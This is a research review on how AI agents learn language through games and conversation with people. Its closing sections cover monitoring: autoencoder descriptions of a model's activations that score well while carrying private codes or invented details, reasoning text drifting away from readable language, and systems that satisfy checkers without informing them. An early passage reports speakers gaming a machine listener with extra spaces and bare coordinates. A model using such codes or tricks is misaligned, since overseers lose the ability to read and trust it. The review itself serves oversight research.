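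The researchers also trained a listener to predict where people look as they hear each word. When they rewarded descriptions that brought this listener's gaze to the target at any point, people succeeded 80.0% of the time with descriptions of 9.5 words. Rewarding each word for moving the gaze closer to the target cut descriptions to 4.0 words, and success fell only slightly, to 75.5%.

Some speakers still learned tricks that worked only on machines. One speaker, trained with ordinary Molmo and rewarded word by word, put extra spaces in 53% of its descriptions, perhaps because this gave the listener more chances to find the object. Its success with a separate machine listener rose from 46% to 52%, but its success with people fell slightly, to 73.9%. The spaces sometimes split words and garbled the computer-generated speech that people heard. Another speaker occasionally sent bare coordinates,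 which Molmo can interpret but a person looking at a photograph can't.

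## What does dialogue with people supply that annotated images do not?

The people who took the listener's place received one message and had to act on it. If "dolphin" puzzled them, they couldn't ask what it meant, and the speaker never found out that they were puzzled. In an ordinary conversation, they would simply have asked. This difference is the basis of an argument that agents have to learn language by talking with people:

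1. To communicate with people, an agent must choose words that suit a particular listener, and it must notice and repair misunderstandings.
2. Annotations record what an image may be called. They don't record why somebody chose those words for that listener, or what the two of them did when the listener misunderstood.
3. A partner trained alongside the speaker can't make up for this, because it adapts to whatever the speaker does.
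4. The agent therefore has to learn these skills in conversation with people.

One agent learned English from single questions about photographs, without any recorded dialogue, and then identified the right image 69% of the time by questioning people. But nobody has shown that an agent can learn to repair misunderstandings with people in the same way.

### Common ground

The idea that conversation involves repair owes much to the psychologist Herbert Clark. He and his co-authors described conversation as a joint effort to build common ground, the shared information that two partners need to understand each other. Chandu and colleagues use this account to explain what most language technology leaves out. Dynamic grounding adds a loop that static grounding lacks:

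1. The person makes a request.
2. The system acknowledges it or asks for clarification.
3. The person confirms or clarifies.
4. They repeat the last two steps until they have the same understanding, and only then does the system look up the answer.

Clark and Susan Brennan also listed ways a medium can help or hinder this process. Partners may see the same things, receive messages as soon as they are sent, take turns in order, and revise their messages. In the survey that tested the label study's speaker, participants saw the speaker's images but had none of the other three advantages.

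Common ground doesn't have to be correct English. Partners develop shortcuts, and Chandu and colleagues consider it acceptable for a word to change its meaning between them as long as they still understand each other. By that standard, two agents can use "punk" to mean "child", even though an outsider would misread them.

### What a record can hold

Annotations can capture some misunderstandings if researchers ask for them. In *Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding*, Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) had online workers build with coloured blocks for a minute and then describe what they had done. Other workers received each description as an instruction. They either carried it out or marked it as unclear and wrote a question.

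They marked 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions (13%) as unclear. For example, an instruction to place four blocks to the east of the highest one prompted the question "Which color blocks?" The writer had just placed the blocks and presumably didn't notice that the colour was missing. An ordinary collection of instructions would not distinguish this one from the rest.

A program trained on these judgements predicted whether an instruction was clear with an F1 score of 0.73, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and a perfect score is 1. An agent can therefore learn something from annotations alone about when to ask a question. But the collection contains questions without replies, so it shows where understanding broke down and not how two people would have restored it.

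Recorded conversations also include the replies. VisDial, a collection of conversations between pairs of online workers, has ten questions and answers about each of 68,000 photographs. Systems usually learn from it by predicting the next answer from a photograph and the human conversation so far. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) point out that this training discards the system's own answer and continues with the human one. If the system calls a dog a cat, the next question still follows from the human's "dog", so the system never has to deal with the confusion its answer would have caused.

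Labels and captions don't show how people repair misunderstandings. Annotations that include recorded conversations can, though a recording can't respond to a new misunderstanding.

### Taking turns without people

Agents can learn to hold long exchanges without a human partner. In *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues, 2017), the speaker sees a photograph of a mammal, while the listener has only short written descriptions of all the mammals. They exchange messages made of zeros and ones for up to ten rounds, and the listener decides when to stop and choose a mammal.

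When the photograph showed one of 60 familiar mammals, the listener's top six choices included the correct one 96.6% of the time. When ten new mammals were added and the photograph showed one of them, the top seven choices included the correct one up to 45% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Conversations lasted longer for animals that a separate image classifier recognised less accurately, with a correlation of −0.81 between the classifier's performance and conversation length. No one had told the listener which animals were hard to recognise.

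As a conversation went on, the listener's messages became more predictable and the speaker's less so. Evtimova and colleagues suggest that the listener was asking more and more specific questions, which were harder to answer. They didn't translate the messages, so this is a guess. The speaker had no memory, so its reply depended only on the photograph and the listener's latest message. It could not keep track of what the two had already established, which is central to Clark's account of common ground.

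Das and colleagues' agents had memory and began with English. They first learned from VisDial, one asking questions and the other answering, and then played a guessing game together. The answerer sees a photograph. The questioner sees only a caption, and after each answer it estimates the list of numbers by which a vision network represents the photograph. Both agents receive the reward

*r*ₜ = *d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ

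where *d*ₜ is the distance between the estimate and the true list after round *t*. If the distance falls from 10 to 7, they earn 3, and if it then rises to 8, they lose 1. The rewards for a whole conversation add up to the total improvement, in this case 2.

Das and colleagues introduced self-play gradually. At first the agents imitated human conversation for nine rounds and played freely in the tenth, and the number of free rounds then grew by one at a time. After this training, the answerer gave fewer evasive replies such as "I can't see", which are common in human answers but don't help a partner guess.

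Self-play also made the agents' conversations easier for people to follow. People read the conversations and guessed which of 16 images each was about. The correct image's average rank in their guesses improved from 3.70 before self-play to 2.73 after it. But the readers could not ask anything themselves, so in Clark's account they would be overhearers. The test shows only that an outsider could follow the conversation.

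### When a person asks the questions

Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the questioning program with a person. Each of 56 online workers played ten games, half of the workers with the answerer from before self-play and half with the one from after it. A worker asked nine questions and then clicked on images until they found the right one. These are the average numbers of guesses, including games in which programs asked the questions:

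| Questioner | Answerer before self-play | Answerer after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Program before self-play | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Program after self-play | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The gain did not carry over to people, who needed slightly more guesses with the answerer trained by self-play, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44). The workers also rated the two answerers about equally on six qualities, including accuracy, fluency and how well they understood questions.

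In the other two rows, where a program asked the questions, changing the answerer also made little or no difference (at most 5.6 to 5.3 guesses), so there was little improvement in the answerer for people to benefit from. Most of the programs' improvement came from changing the questioner. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test that change with people, though they suggested a study in which a person answers the trained questioner as future work. The result therefore seems to support a narrower conclusion than the one researchers often cite it for, that success between programs doesn't predict success with people.

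### What to ask and how to say it

In *Dialog without Dialog Data*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested an agent that asks people questions to find out which of several images they have in mind. The agent had never learned from a dialogue.

The questioner learned English from VQAv2, a collection of standalone questions that people asked about photographs. Each question comes with at least one pair of similar photographs that have different answers, such as two pictures of birds for "What is in the bird's beak?" Each pair can serve as a one-question game.

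The questioner has three main parts:

- The planner looks at the images and the answers so far, and decides what to ask about. It writes this down as a list of 128 entries, each with four possible values.
- The speaker module turns the list into an English question. It receives no other information.
- The predictor uses the conversation to guess the image.

Training begins with human questions. A temporary encoder converts each question into a list *z*, from which the speaker module has to reconstruct the question. Training maximises

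E[log *p*(question | *z*)] − (1/128) Σₙ KL(*q*(*z*ₙ) ‖ uniform)

Here *q*(*z*ₙ) is the encoder's distribution over the four values of entry *n*. The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises each entry's distribution for differing from uniform, and so penalises the entry for carrying information. The list should therefore keep what matters for the question and leave out the rest.

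The researchers then freeze the speaker module and train the other parts on the guessing game, with a program giving the answers. This training can change what the agent asks about, but not how the speaker module puts a given list into words. The rerankers of Lazaridou and colleagues preserved English in a similar way, because they could only choose among ready-made captions.

Cogswell and colleagues compared this agent with two others. One had learned from the human questions but not from the game. The other was fine-tuned in the ordinary way, so the game also changed its speaker module. The table gives each agent's success with the answering program, then its perplexity, which is lower when a model of human questions predicts the agent's wording better.

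| Game | No game training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Frozen speaker module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 similar photographs, 1 question | 73%, 2.6 | 71%, 10.6 | 82%, 2.6 |
| 9 everyday photographs, 9 questions | 18%, 2.7 | 78%, 40.7 | 53%, 2.6 |
| 9 animal photographs, 9 questions | 47%, 2.5 | 48%, 12.6 | 74%, 2.4 |
| 9 bird photographs, 9 questions | 36%, 2.6 | 38%, 20.9 | 74%, 2.5 |

In games with nine everyday photographs, the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning won far more games than the one with the frozen speaker module, but its questions had drifted far from human ones. It lost its advantage in wins on the animal and bird photographs, which came from different collections than the one used to teach it English.

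Finally, online workers answered the agents' questions in real time, and each agent guessed the image after four answers. The agent with the frozen speaker module was right 69% of the time, compared with 45% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23% without game training. If there were four images to choose from, as in the researchers' other tests with people, 23% is no better than chance (25%).

Cogswell and colleagues don't state how many games the workers played. The exact percentages (69.39, 44.90 and 22.92) match 34 out of 49, 22 out of 49 and 11 out of 48, so each agent probably played about 49 games. If so, the 24-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to be luck, but the true lead could be anywhere from about 5 to 43 points.

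Even a smaller lead would suggest that agents can learn to talk with people without talking to them during training. This agent trained without a human partner or recorded conversations, yet people understood its questions well enough to give useful answers. Its annotations were unusually suitable, though, because a question that separates two similar photographs already records a choice of words for a purpose, unlike a label or an ordinary caption.

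The agent also learned less about conversation than its success suggests, because most of its improvement came from combining the answers better. Averaged over ten versions of the game with the answering program, it scored 72% after learning from human questions, 80% once it could keep track of several answers, and 81% after it had also learned to choose its questions.

The test did not involve repair either. The agent always asked and the worker always answered. A worker who found a question confusing could not say so, and the agent could not check an answer that seemed odd.

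### Learning from corrections

Corrections give a learner information that a game score does not. Yu, Eshghi and Lemon (2017), in *Learning how to learn*, used 177 conversations in which one person taught another made-up words for colours and shapes. In one, the learner called a red square "sako wakaki", which means "red triangle". The tutor replied that the colour was right but the shape was wrong, and gave "burchak" as the word for "square". In another, the learner asked whether the new word "aylana" was a colour, learned that it was a shape, and then checked the whole phrase with the tutor.

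In a referential game, the reward for "sako wakaki" would show only that the message had failed. The tutor's reply identified the wrong word and gave the correct one. A caption would also have supplied the correct words, but it could not have been a response to this learner's mistake.

Yu and colleagues trained a program to learn colours and shapes from a simulated tutor built from 177 conversations. The program asked for help only when its confidence fell below a threshold. The researchers counted the tutor's effort as 5 points for naming a colour or shape and half a point for answering yes or no.

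After 500 objects, a learner with a fixed confidence threshold of 95% was about 87% accurate. One that had learned to adjust its threshold was about 85% accurate and needed significantly less effort from the tutor. Two others lowered their thresholds on a preset schedule, stopped asking too soon, and finished at 76% and 77%. An agent that can judge its own uncertainty can therefore save much of a tutor's time, although these savings were measured with simple objects and a simulated tutor.

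In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) put real people in the tutor's role. In their game, a player sees stacks of coloured blocks and a target arrangement. The computer can move the blocks, but it isn't shown the target and starts with no language. The player types an instruction in any language, including an invented one. The computer shows a ranked list of possible results, the player picks the one they meant, and the computer learns from that choice.

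A hundred people played, typing 10,223 instructions, about 100 each. Lazaridou and colleagues' pilot agents needed about 16,000 games to communicate effectively. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the computer gets much more information when a player picks the intended result than when it receives only a report of success or failure.

The computer also benefited from considering why a player had chosen particular words. Suppose it has learned one instruction, "remove red". When the player types "remove cyan", the familiar word "remove" makes it give removing red blocks a probability of 0.6 and removing cyan blocks only 0.2. A person would reason that the player would have said "remove red" again if they had meant red. Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into the computer:

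1. For each meaning, it compares how well the two instructions fit. "Remove red" fits removing red blocks with a probability of 0.8, so the share for "remove cyan" is 0.6/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.43. For removing cyan blocks, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, so the share for "remove cyan" is 0.67.
2. It rescales the shares for "remove cyan" so that they add up to 1 over all meanings, including some others that together have a share of 0.67. Removing cyan blocks now has a probability of 0.38, and removing red blocks 0.24.

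This improved accuracy by 8% for the ten most successful players. The computer had no record of why players chose their words and only assumed that they were cooperative, so an agent can infer some of what annotations leave out. The assumption works for players who use words consistently, but it would mislead the computer if a player used two words for the same thing.

Many players adapted in turn by becoming more consistent, precise and concise. Those who combined words systematically and avoided synonyms tended to do better. One of the two partners was a person, so at least that person understood the resulting language.

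### Who adapts to whom

*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models (Llama 3 70B) and 15 mixed pairs. All of them learned made-up words, such as "watopo", for simple pictures that differed in shape, colour and number. They then played a referential game using these words, with four pictures to choose from, and could change the words as they played.

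Pairs of people improved from 52% in the first of four rounds to 80% in the last. Mixed pairs reached 66%, above the 25% expected from guessing but below the other two groups. The researchers think mixed pairs might have improved further with more time, since their scores were still rising.

Pairs of models often gave several pictures the same name. Only 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for pairs of people, and their labels were longer. When a model was paired with a person, the labels were closer to those of human pairs in both uniqueness and length. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the models were more flexible than their human partners. They may be right, but a person produced half of the messages in each mixed pair, which could make the vocabulary more human-like even if the model hardly adapted.

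The model's weights did not change during the game. It learned from a list of words and pictures in its prompt, which the computer updated as the model produced new labels. Any adaptation therefore lasted only for that session and would not carry over to the next person. The experiment also used invented words and simple shapes, so it doesn't show whether contact with people would keep an agent's English from drifting.

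### What is worth a person's time

The argument is right about partners trained alongside the speaker. Such partners can teach an agent to take turns and ask for more information, but they can't teach it which words people use, and they can reward it for abandoning the words it knows. There are remedies besides live conversation. Cogswell and colleagues froze the part of the agent that produces English, and Lazaridou and colleagues used a fixed listener whose results predicted success with people.

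Annotations also lack the back-and-forth of conversation, but how much this matters depends on the task. An agent may need only a good collection of human questions to ask an understandable one, but it has to respond to the other person when clearing up a misunderstanding. It might learn how from recorded conversations or a simulated tutor. The studies don't show whether this would work, because Cogswell and colleagues' agent could not receive corrections and Yu and colleagues' learner never interacted with a person.

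Human partners can be less expensive than one might expect. Wang and colleagues paid their players $3 each, or about three cents per instruction. At that rate, the pilot study's 16,000 games would have cost roughly $500. Conversations cost more. Chattopadhyay and colleagues paid $5 for ten games, before bonuses, so 16,000 games would cost $8,000. Das and colleagues used 10,000 conversations for each step of training in a preliminary experiment with only 64 objects, which would cost $5,000 a step at the same 50 cents per conversation.

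Human partners are also slow. Each session in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study took about 70 minutes, for a language that described 27 pictures. An agent that begins with random symbols would waste nearly all of that time, so it is better spent on an agent that already knows the usual words from annotations and asks only when it is unsure.

Testing with people is much cheaper than training with them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' 560 games cost $280 in basic pay, plus bonuses of up to $3 per worker, and took about 28 hours of people's time. These games were enough to show that two answerers were about equally useful to people, which neither the programs' scores nor the judgements of people reading finished conversations had shown.

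## Do pretrained vision-language models escape these limits?

A pretrained vision-language model has learned from vast numbers of captioned images and written conversations, so it uses English words in their usual senses before it plays any game, which is what Lazaridou and colleagues wanted for their agents. But when people and one such model, GPT-5.2, had to agree on names for unfamiliar objects, they mostly failed. Another model learned to agree on names from simulated games, without talking to people. Rewards can also create new problems, because a model can earn them with fluent English that tells a reader very little.

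### Matching baskets

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, adapted a task that Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs used in 1986 to study how partners build common ground. A round goes like this:

1. The director, who acts as the speaker, sees 12 pictures of baskets in a particular order. The matcher, who acts as the listener, has the same pictures and four others.
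2. The director describes the baskets one at a time in a text chat. Both partners can write as much as they like, so the matcher can ask questions.
3. The matcher puts the baskets in order.

Each pair played four rounds with the same 12 baskets in a new order each time. English has no separate names for such baskets, so it helps to invent some. One pair of people settled on "scary rodent" for one basket.

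GPT-5.2 played with its reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly. The researchers tested all four combinations of people and models:

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | Fewest, and falling |
| Model | Model | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | About three times as many in round 1, not falling |
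| Model | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | About twice as many in round 1, not falling |
| Person | Model | 22 | Lowest of the four | No significant change | Most of all, with no significant fall |

Pairs of people used shorter and shorter descriptions and reached more than 90% accuracy by the last round. When the model directed a person, accuracy fell by an average of about 46 points between the first and last rounds. The model kept adding new words to its descriptions of baskets that the person had already identified.

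As matcher, GPT-5.2 often repeated a whole description back and asked for confirmation, whether or not there was any doubt. Even when a model director answered such a question appropriately, the model matcher sometimes chose the wrong basket. People sometimes gave up trying to clarify things with a model director. The model could produce the questions and confirmations that interactive grounding requires, but it did not adapt them to its partner's needs.

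Accuracy fell partly because the model director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, so a matcher could understand every description and still score badly. When the researchers switched reasoning on for pairs of models, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% in all four rounds. This is weak evidence that reasoning solves the problem, because they ran each setting only once or twice and a single basket changes accuracy by 8 percentage points. The conversations remained long even with reasoning on, although the instructions in the main experiment had asked for concise messages. The failure to shorten descriptions therefore looks more robust than the fall in accuracy, at least for GPT-5.2, which newer models have replaced.

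Other studies conflict on whether models can form conventions even with each other. According to Zeng and colleagues, Jones and colleagues (2026) had pairs identify abstract shapes over 50 rounds. Pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording, but pairs of one person and one model did poorly, even when the researchers prompted the model to write more like a person. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) describes a test by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of models did not form conventions as people do.

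Bingham proposes an explicit record of the names the partners have agreed on, are still negotiating or have ruled out. A person could inspect and correct this record. So far the system has only followed recorded conversations. Its best guess from one description was right 42% of the time, compared with 77–80% for people.

### Learning to be brief

A model can learn to shorten its descriptions without practising on people. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker based on the model Gemma 3 in simulated games. Each game has four images, and each image is the target five times. One turn works as follows:

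1. The speaker receives the images, the target and a record of the earlier turns, and produces four descriptions.
2. The listener makes a guess from each description.
3. The computer takes the shortest description that led to a correct guess and pairs it with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. Training makes the speaker more likely to produce the preferred description in each pair.

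Suppose the listener guesses correctly from "a brown dog running across a lawn" and from "brown dog", but wrongly from "dog". The computer then ranks "brown dog" above the other two. It never compares a description with those from earlier turns, so it does not directly reward the speaker for reusing a name. Reuse can still be rewarded indirectly, because the listener also receives the record, and a name that has already worked can work again even if it is short.

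In the games with photographs, the listener had learned from ordinary human captions and stayed fixed while the speaker trained, much like the listener in the 2020 caption study. The researchers used no recorded conversations beyond Gemma's existing training.

They then recruited 125 people to play as listeners with the trained speaker and with comparison speakers. After each guess, the person saw the right answer. Over a game with photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, which are abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster as the games went on, which could be partly because they got to know the images. But by the last repetition, they also responded significantly faster to the trained speaker than to the comparison speakers.

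Shorter messages came with lower accuracy. People were more accurate with a speaker that had learned from success alone, but its messages were much longer and did not get shorter. A speaker rewarded only for short messages did little better than chance when another model was the listener. The gains also depend on the model. A speaker based on a different one, Pixtral, shortened its messages by only 13%, again with a model as the listener.

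The result is encouraging because the conventions formed during the game with the person. The agents that used "Mike has a hat" as a private signal had settled its meaning during training, when no person was there to learn it. The speaker trained by Vaduguru and colleagues had learned a general habit of reusing what worked earlier in the same game, and the person had seen those earlier turns too. But the human listeners could only click on an image and couldn't say that a description was confusing, so the experiment does not test repair.

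### New words for ten pictures

Models can also stop using ordinary English when instructed to. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) gave existing models ten images and told the speaker to invent a concise language for describing them. They changed only the instructions and did not train the models.

GPT-4o, playing with a copy of itself, identified the right flag 89% of the time in the invented language and 79% in ordinary English when descriptions were about ten characters long. Accuracy was also higher with the invented language on everyday photographs at every description length tested, but not consistently on computer-generated scenes containing several simple objects.

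GPT-4o's dictionaries averaged 10.6 entries for the ten images, and many entries were blends of English words, such as "Snowswoop". A dictionary with one name per picture resembles the holistic codes of smaller agents, and it works less well when a scene contains several objects in different arrangements. The measure of length also leaves out the dictionary. If a listener needs ten definitions before it can understand one short word, the language saves effort only when the partners use it many times.

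GPT-4o sometimes coined words without being told to invent a language, such as "Surfdog" when it had to describe an image in a single word of ordinary English. People and models that did not know the invented vocabularies generally understood them less well than ordinary English.

### Describing a model's activations in English

A harder case arises when the text looks like ordinary English and the reader has no image to check it against. As a language model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers called an activation. A natural language autoencoder tries to put this state into words:

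1. A describing model receives one activation from the model that people want to monitor, and writes a short English description of it.
2. A reconstructing model receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the reward.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when both models began as exact copies of the monitored model. Developers therefore first train the two models on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text that produced those activations, then train them together. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model that describes activations is trained by reinforcement learning, based on how well the other model reconstructs the activation from the description, while the other model learns to interpret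 the descriptions.

Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this is a referential game with a joint listener. The describing model is the speaker, and the reconstructing model is a listener that must rebuild the target rather than pick it out. Both start with English and then train on a reward that does not score their English, much like the agents that translated French into German by way of English. The speaker in the label study, by contrast, kept training on the human labels throughout the game.

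The relabelling argument therefore applies to whole sentences. Suppose the describing model reports every user asking for a refund as making a threat, and vice versa, and the reconstructing model swaps them back. The reconstruction is as good as before, but a person who reads the description will believe the wrong thing. Denamganaï proves that any reader who takes words at face value can be misled in this way, so no reconstruction score can show that the words have their ordinary meaning.

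The proof only concerns what is possible, and in practice systems with higher scores might still be easier to read. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, suggests that the score is a poor guide to readability. They started one autoencoder on plausible descriptions and another on implausible ones. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 70% and 68% of the variation in the activations, but a language model judged 7.6% of one autoencoder's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's.

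### The right conversation, the wrong details

Denamganaï then measured what a reader can learn from the descriptions produced by two publicly released autoencoders, using about 95 conversations for each. One autoencoder describes activations from Qwen2.5-7B and the other describes activations from Gemma 3. A separate language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, such as a summary of what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims.

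A reader scores the accounts using the description of an activation from the end of the conversation. The true account is compared with true accounts of other conversations in the identification test, and with the false versions in the discrimination test. The test score is the share of these alternatives that the reader ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 50%.

A reader may also notice that one account looks different from the rest without using the description at all. To allow for this, the researcher repeated each discrimination test with evidence from the wrong conversation, and calculated

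gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) / (100% − score with wrong evidence)

For example, a language model reading Qwen's descriptions scored 61.5%, compared with 56.3% with the wrong descriptions. Its gain was therefore 5.2/43.7, or about 12%. These are the results for Qwen:

| Reader | Evidence | Identification score | Discrimination score | With wrong evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
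| Language model | Conversation itself | 97.0% | 99.9% | 60.3% | 99.7% |
| Language model | Description | 85.7% | 61.5% | 56.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen's reconstructing model | Description | 78.6% | 52.6% | 42.4% | 17.8% |
| Gemma's reconstructing model | Description | 80.6% | 44.5% | 32.3% | 18.1% |

The descriptions usually let a reader recognise the conversation but did little to help them reject a false account of it. When the researcher reworded the true accounts, the gains of the two reconstructing models fell to 2% and 7%, neither clearly different from zero, because these models had mostly been responding to wording. The language model kept its gains of about 12% with Qwen's descriptions and about 25% with Gemma's.

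The likely reason is that the reward compares each reconstruction with only one activation, so a description doesn't have to rule out alternatives. Denamganaï leaves proving this to future work, but it is consistent with experiments by Ben Zion and colleagues, in which agents were worse at picking out a target if they had learned to reconstruct images.

An autoencoder would be more useful for detecting what a conversation does not show than for checking facts already in it, so Denamganaï tested whether readers could tell why a model had given an answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured option D. If a model switched to D only when it received the hint, the hint had caused the answer. In other, similar-looking prompts, the hint pointed to the answer that the model had also given without it.

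A simple classifier that read the activation directly could tell them apart, scoring 0.72 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance, so the information was present. But none of more than a thousand descriptions mentioned a hint, and no reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%. The descriptions all came from one point in the text, just before the answer, so descriptions from other points might mention a hint. All the readers in these experiments were models standing in for people.

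### Private codes in autoencoders

If the describing and reconstructing models had developed a private language, an outside model would get little from it. Denamganaï tested this by swapping the reconstructing models, as shown in the table. Gemma's reconstructing model discriminated as well as Qwen's when reading Qwen's descriptions, so a private language can't explain the failure there. With Gemma's descriptions and the original wording, Gemma's reconstructing model gained 12 points more than Qwen's, which suggests some private conventions. But both systems failed to discriminate, so these conventions are not the main cause of the failure.

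*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found private codes more clearly in a small artificial setting. The texts were filled-in templates, so the researcher knew exactly what each activation should contain. The models first learned from correct descriptions. After joint training, the models in all five standard runs produced descriptions containing a false word that the reconstruction depended on, like "punk" for "child" in the translation game.

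When an independently trained model did the reconstruction, the share of these words that had an effect fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true words kept their effect. In one case, the code used a blank whose value had not yet appeared in the text, so the describing model could not have determined what belonged there.

Dingeto also changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder. Only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction, though this is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that matter. Rewording a description did little harm, but hiding its main words ruined the reconstruction. The released system therefore seems to depend mostly on the description's general subject, which agrees with Denamganaï's results. Private codes can develop even after training on correct English, but vague descriptions with invented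 details seem to be the bigger problem in the released systems.

Rewarding the describing model for claims that affect the reconstruction did not help, because it learned to structure its sentences differently. Dingeto had more success changing the monitored model, by training it with simple classifiers that had to read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial setting, newly trained describing models then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. With a small pretrained language model, the describing models were right only 44–46% of the time.

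### Reasoning text and human oversight

People can look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that many language models write before they answer, but Sullivan and Koller proved that this text can drift too. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first seeing human examples of reasoning, mixed languages and was often hard to read. For its successor, R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance.

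Someone who knows both languages may still be able to follow reasoning that mixes them, so the mixture is not a private code. In the terms used for smaller agents, this is structural drift and not necessarily semantic drift. DeepSeek's remedy, like a reward for fluent English, acts only on form and would not detect a word used in the wrong sense.

Reasoning also resembles a game with a joint listener, because the model that writes the text also uses it, so any change in how it writes can come with a matching change in how it reads. Autoencoder descriptions differ, as Denamganaï notes, because another model writes them afterwards and they never affect what the monitored model does, even when they are wrong. Changing the reasoning, however, may change the answer.

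The comparison with small agents is weaker in other ways. Those agents adapted too readily to one partner, whereas GPT-5.2 adapted too little to its human partners. Its weights did not change during the conversation, so the basket experiment shows a lack of adjustment, not drift. A pretrained model also starts with a language that people share, so its errors are more likely than a small agent's to look like ordinary English, which makes them harder to notice.

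This affects proposals for human oversight. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, proposes keeping the messages machines send each other close to human language. It also proposes having people occasionally try to understand these messages, and heavily penalising any they can't. But it warns that systems could learn to satisfy the people checking them without improving those people's understanding.

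The autoencoders show how this could happen. Their descriptions are in readable English, so they could pass a test that measures only whether a person can understand them. Denamganaï's discrimination test is stricter because the reader must also use the text to tell a true account from a similar false one.
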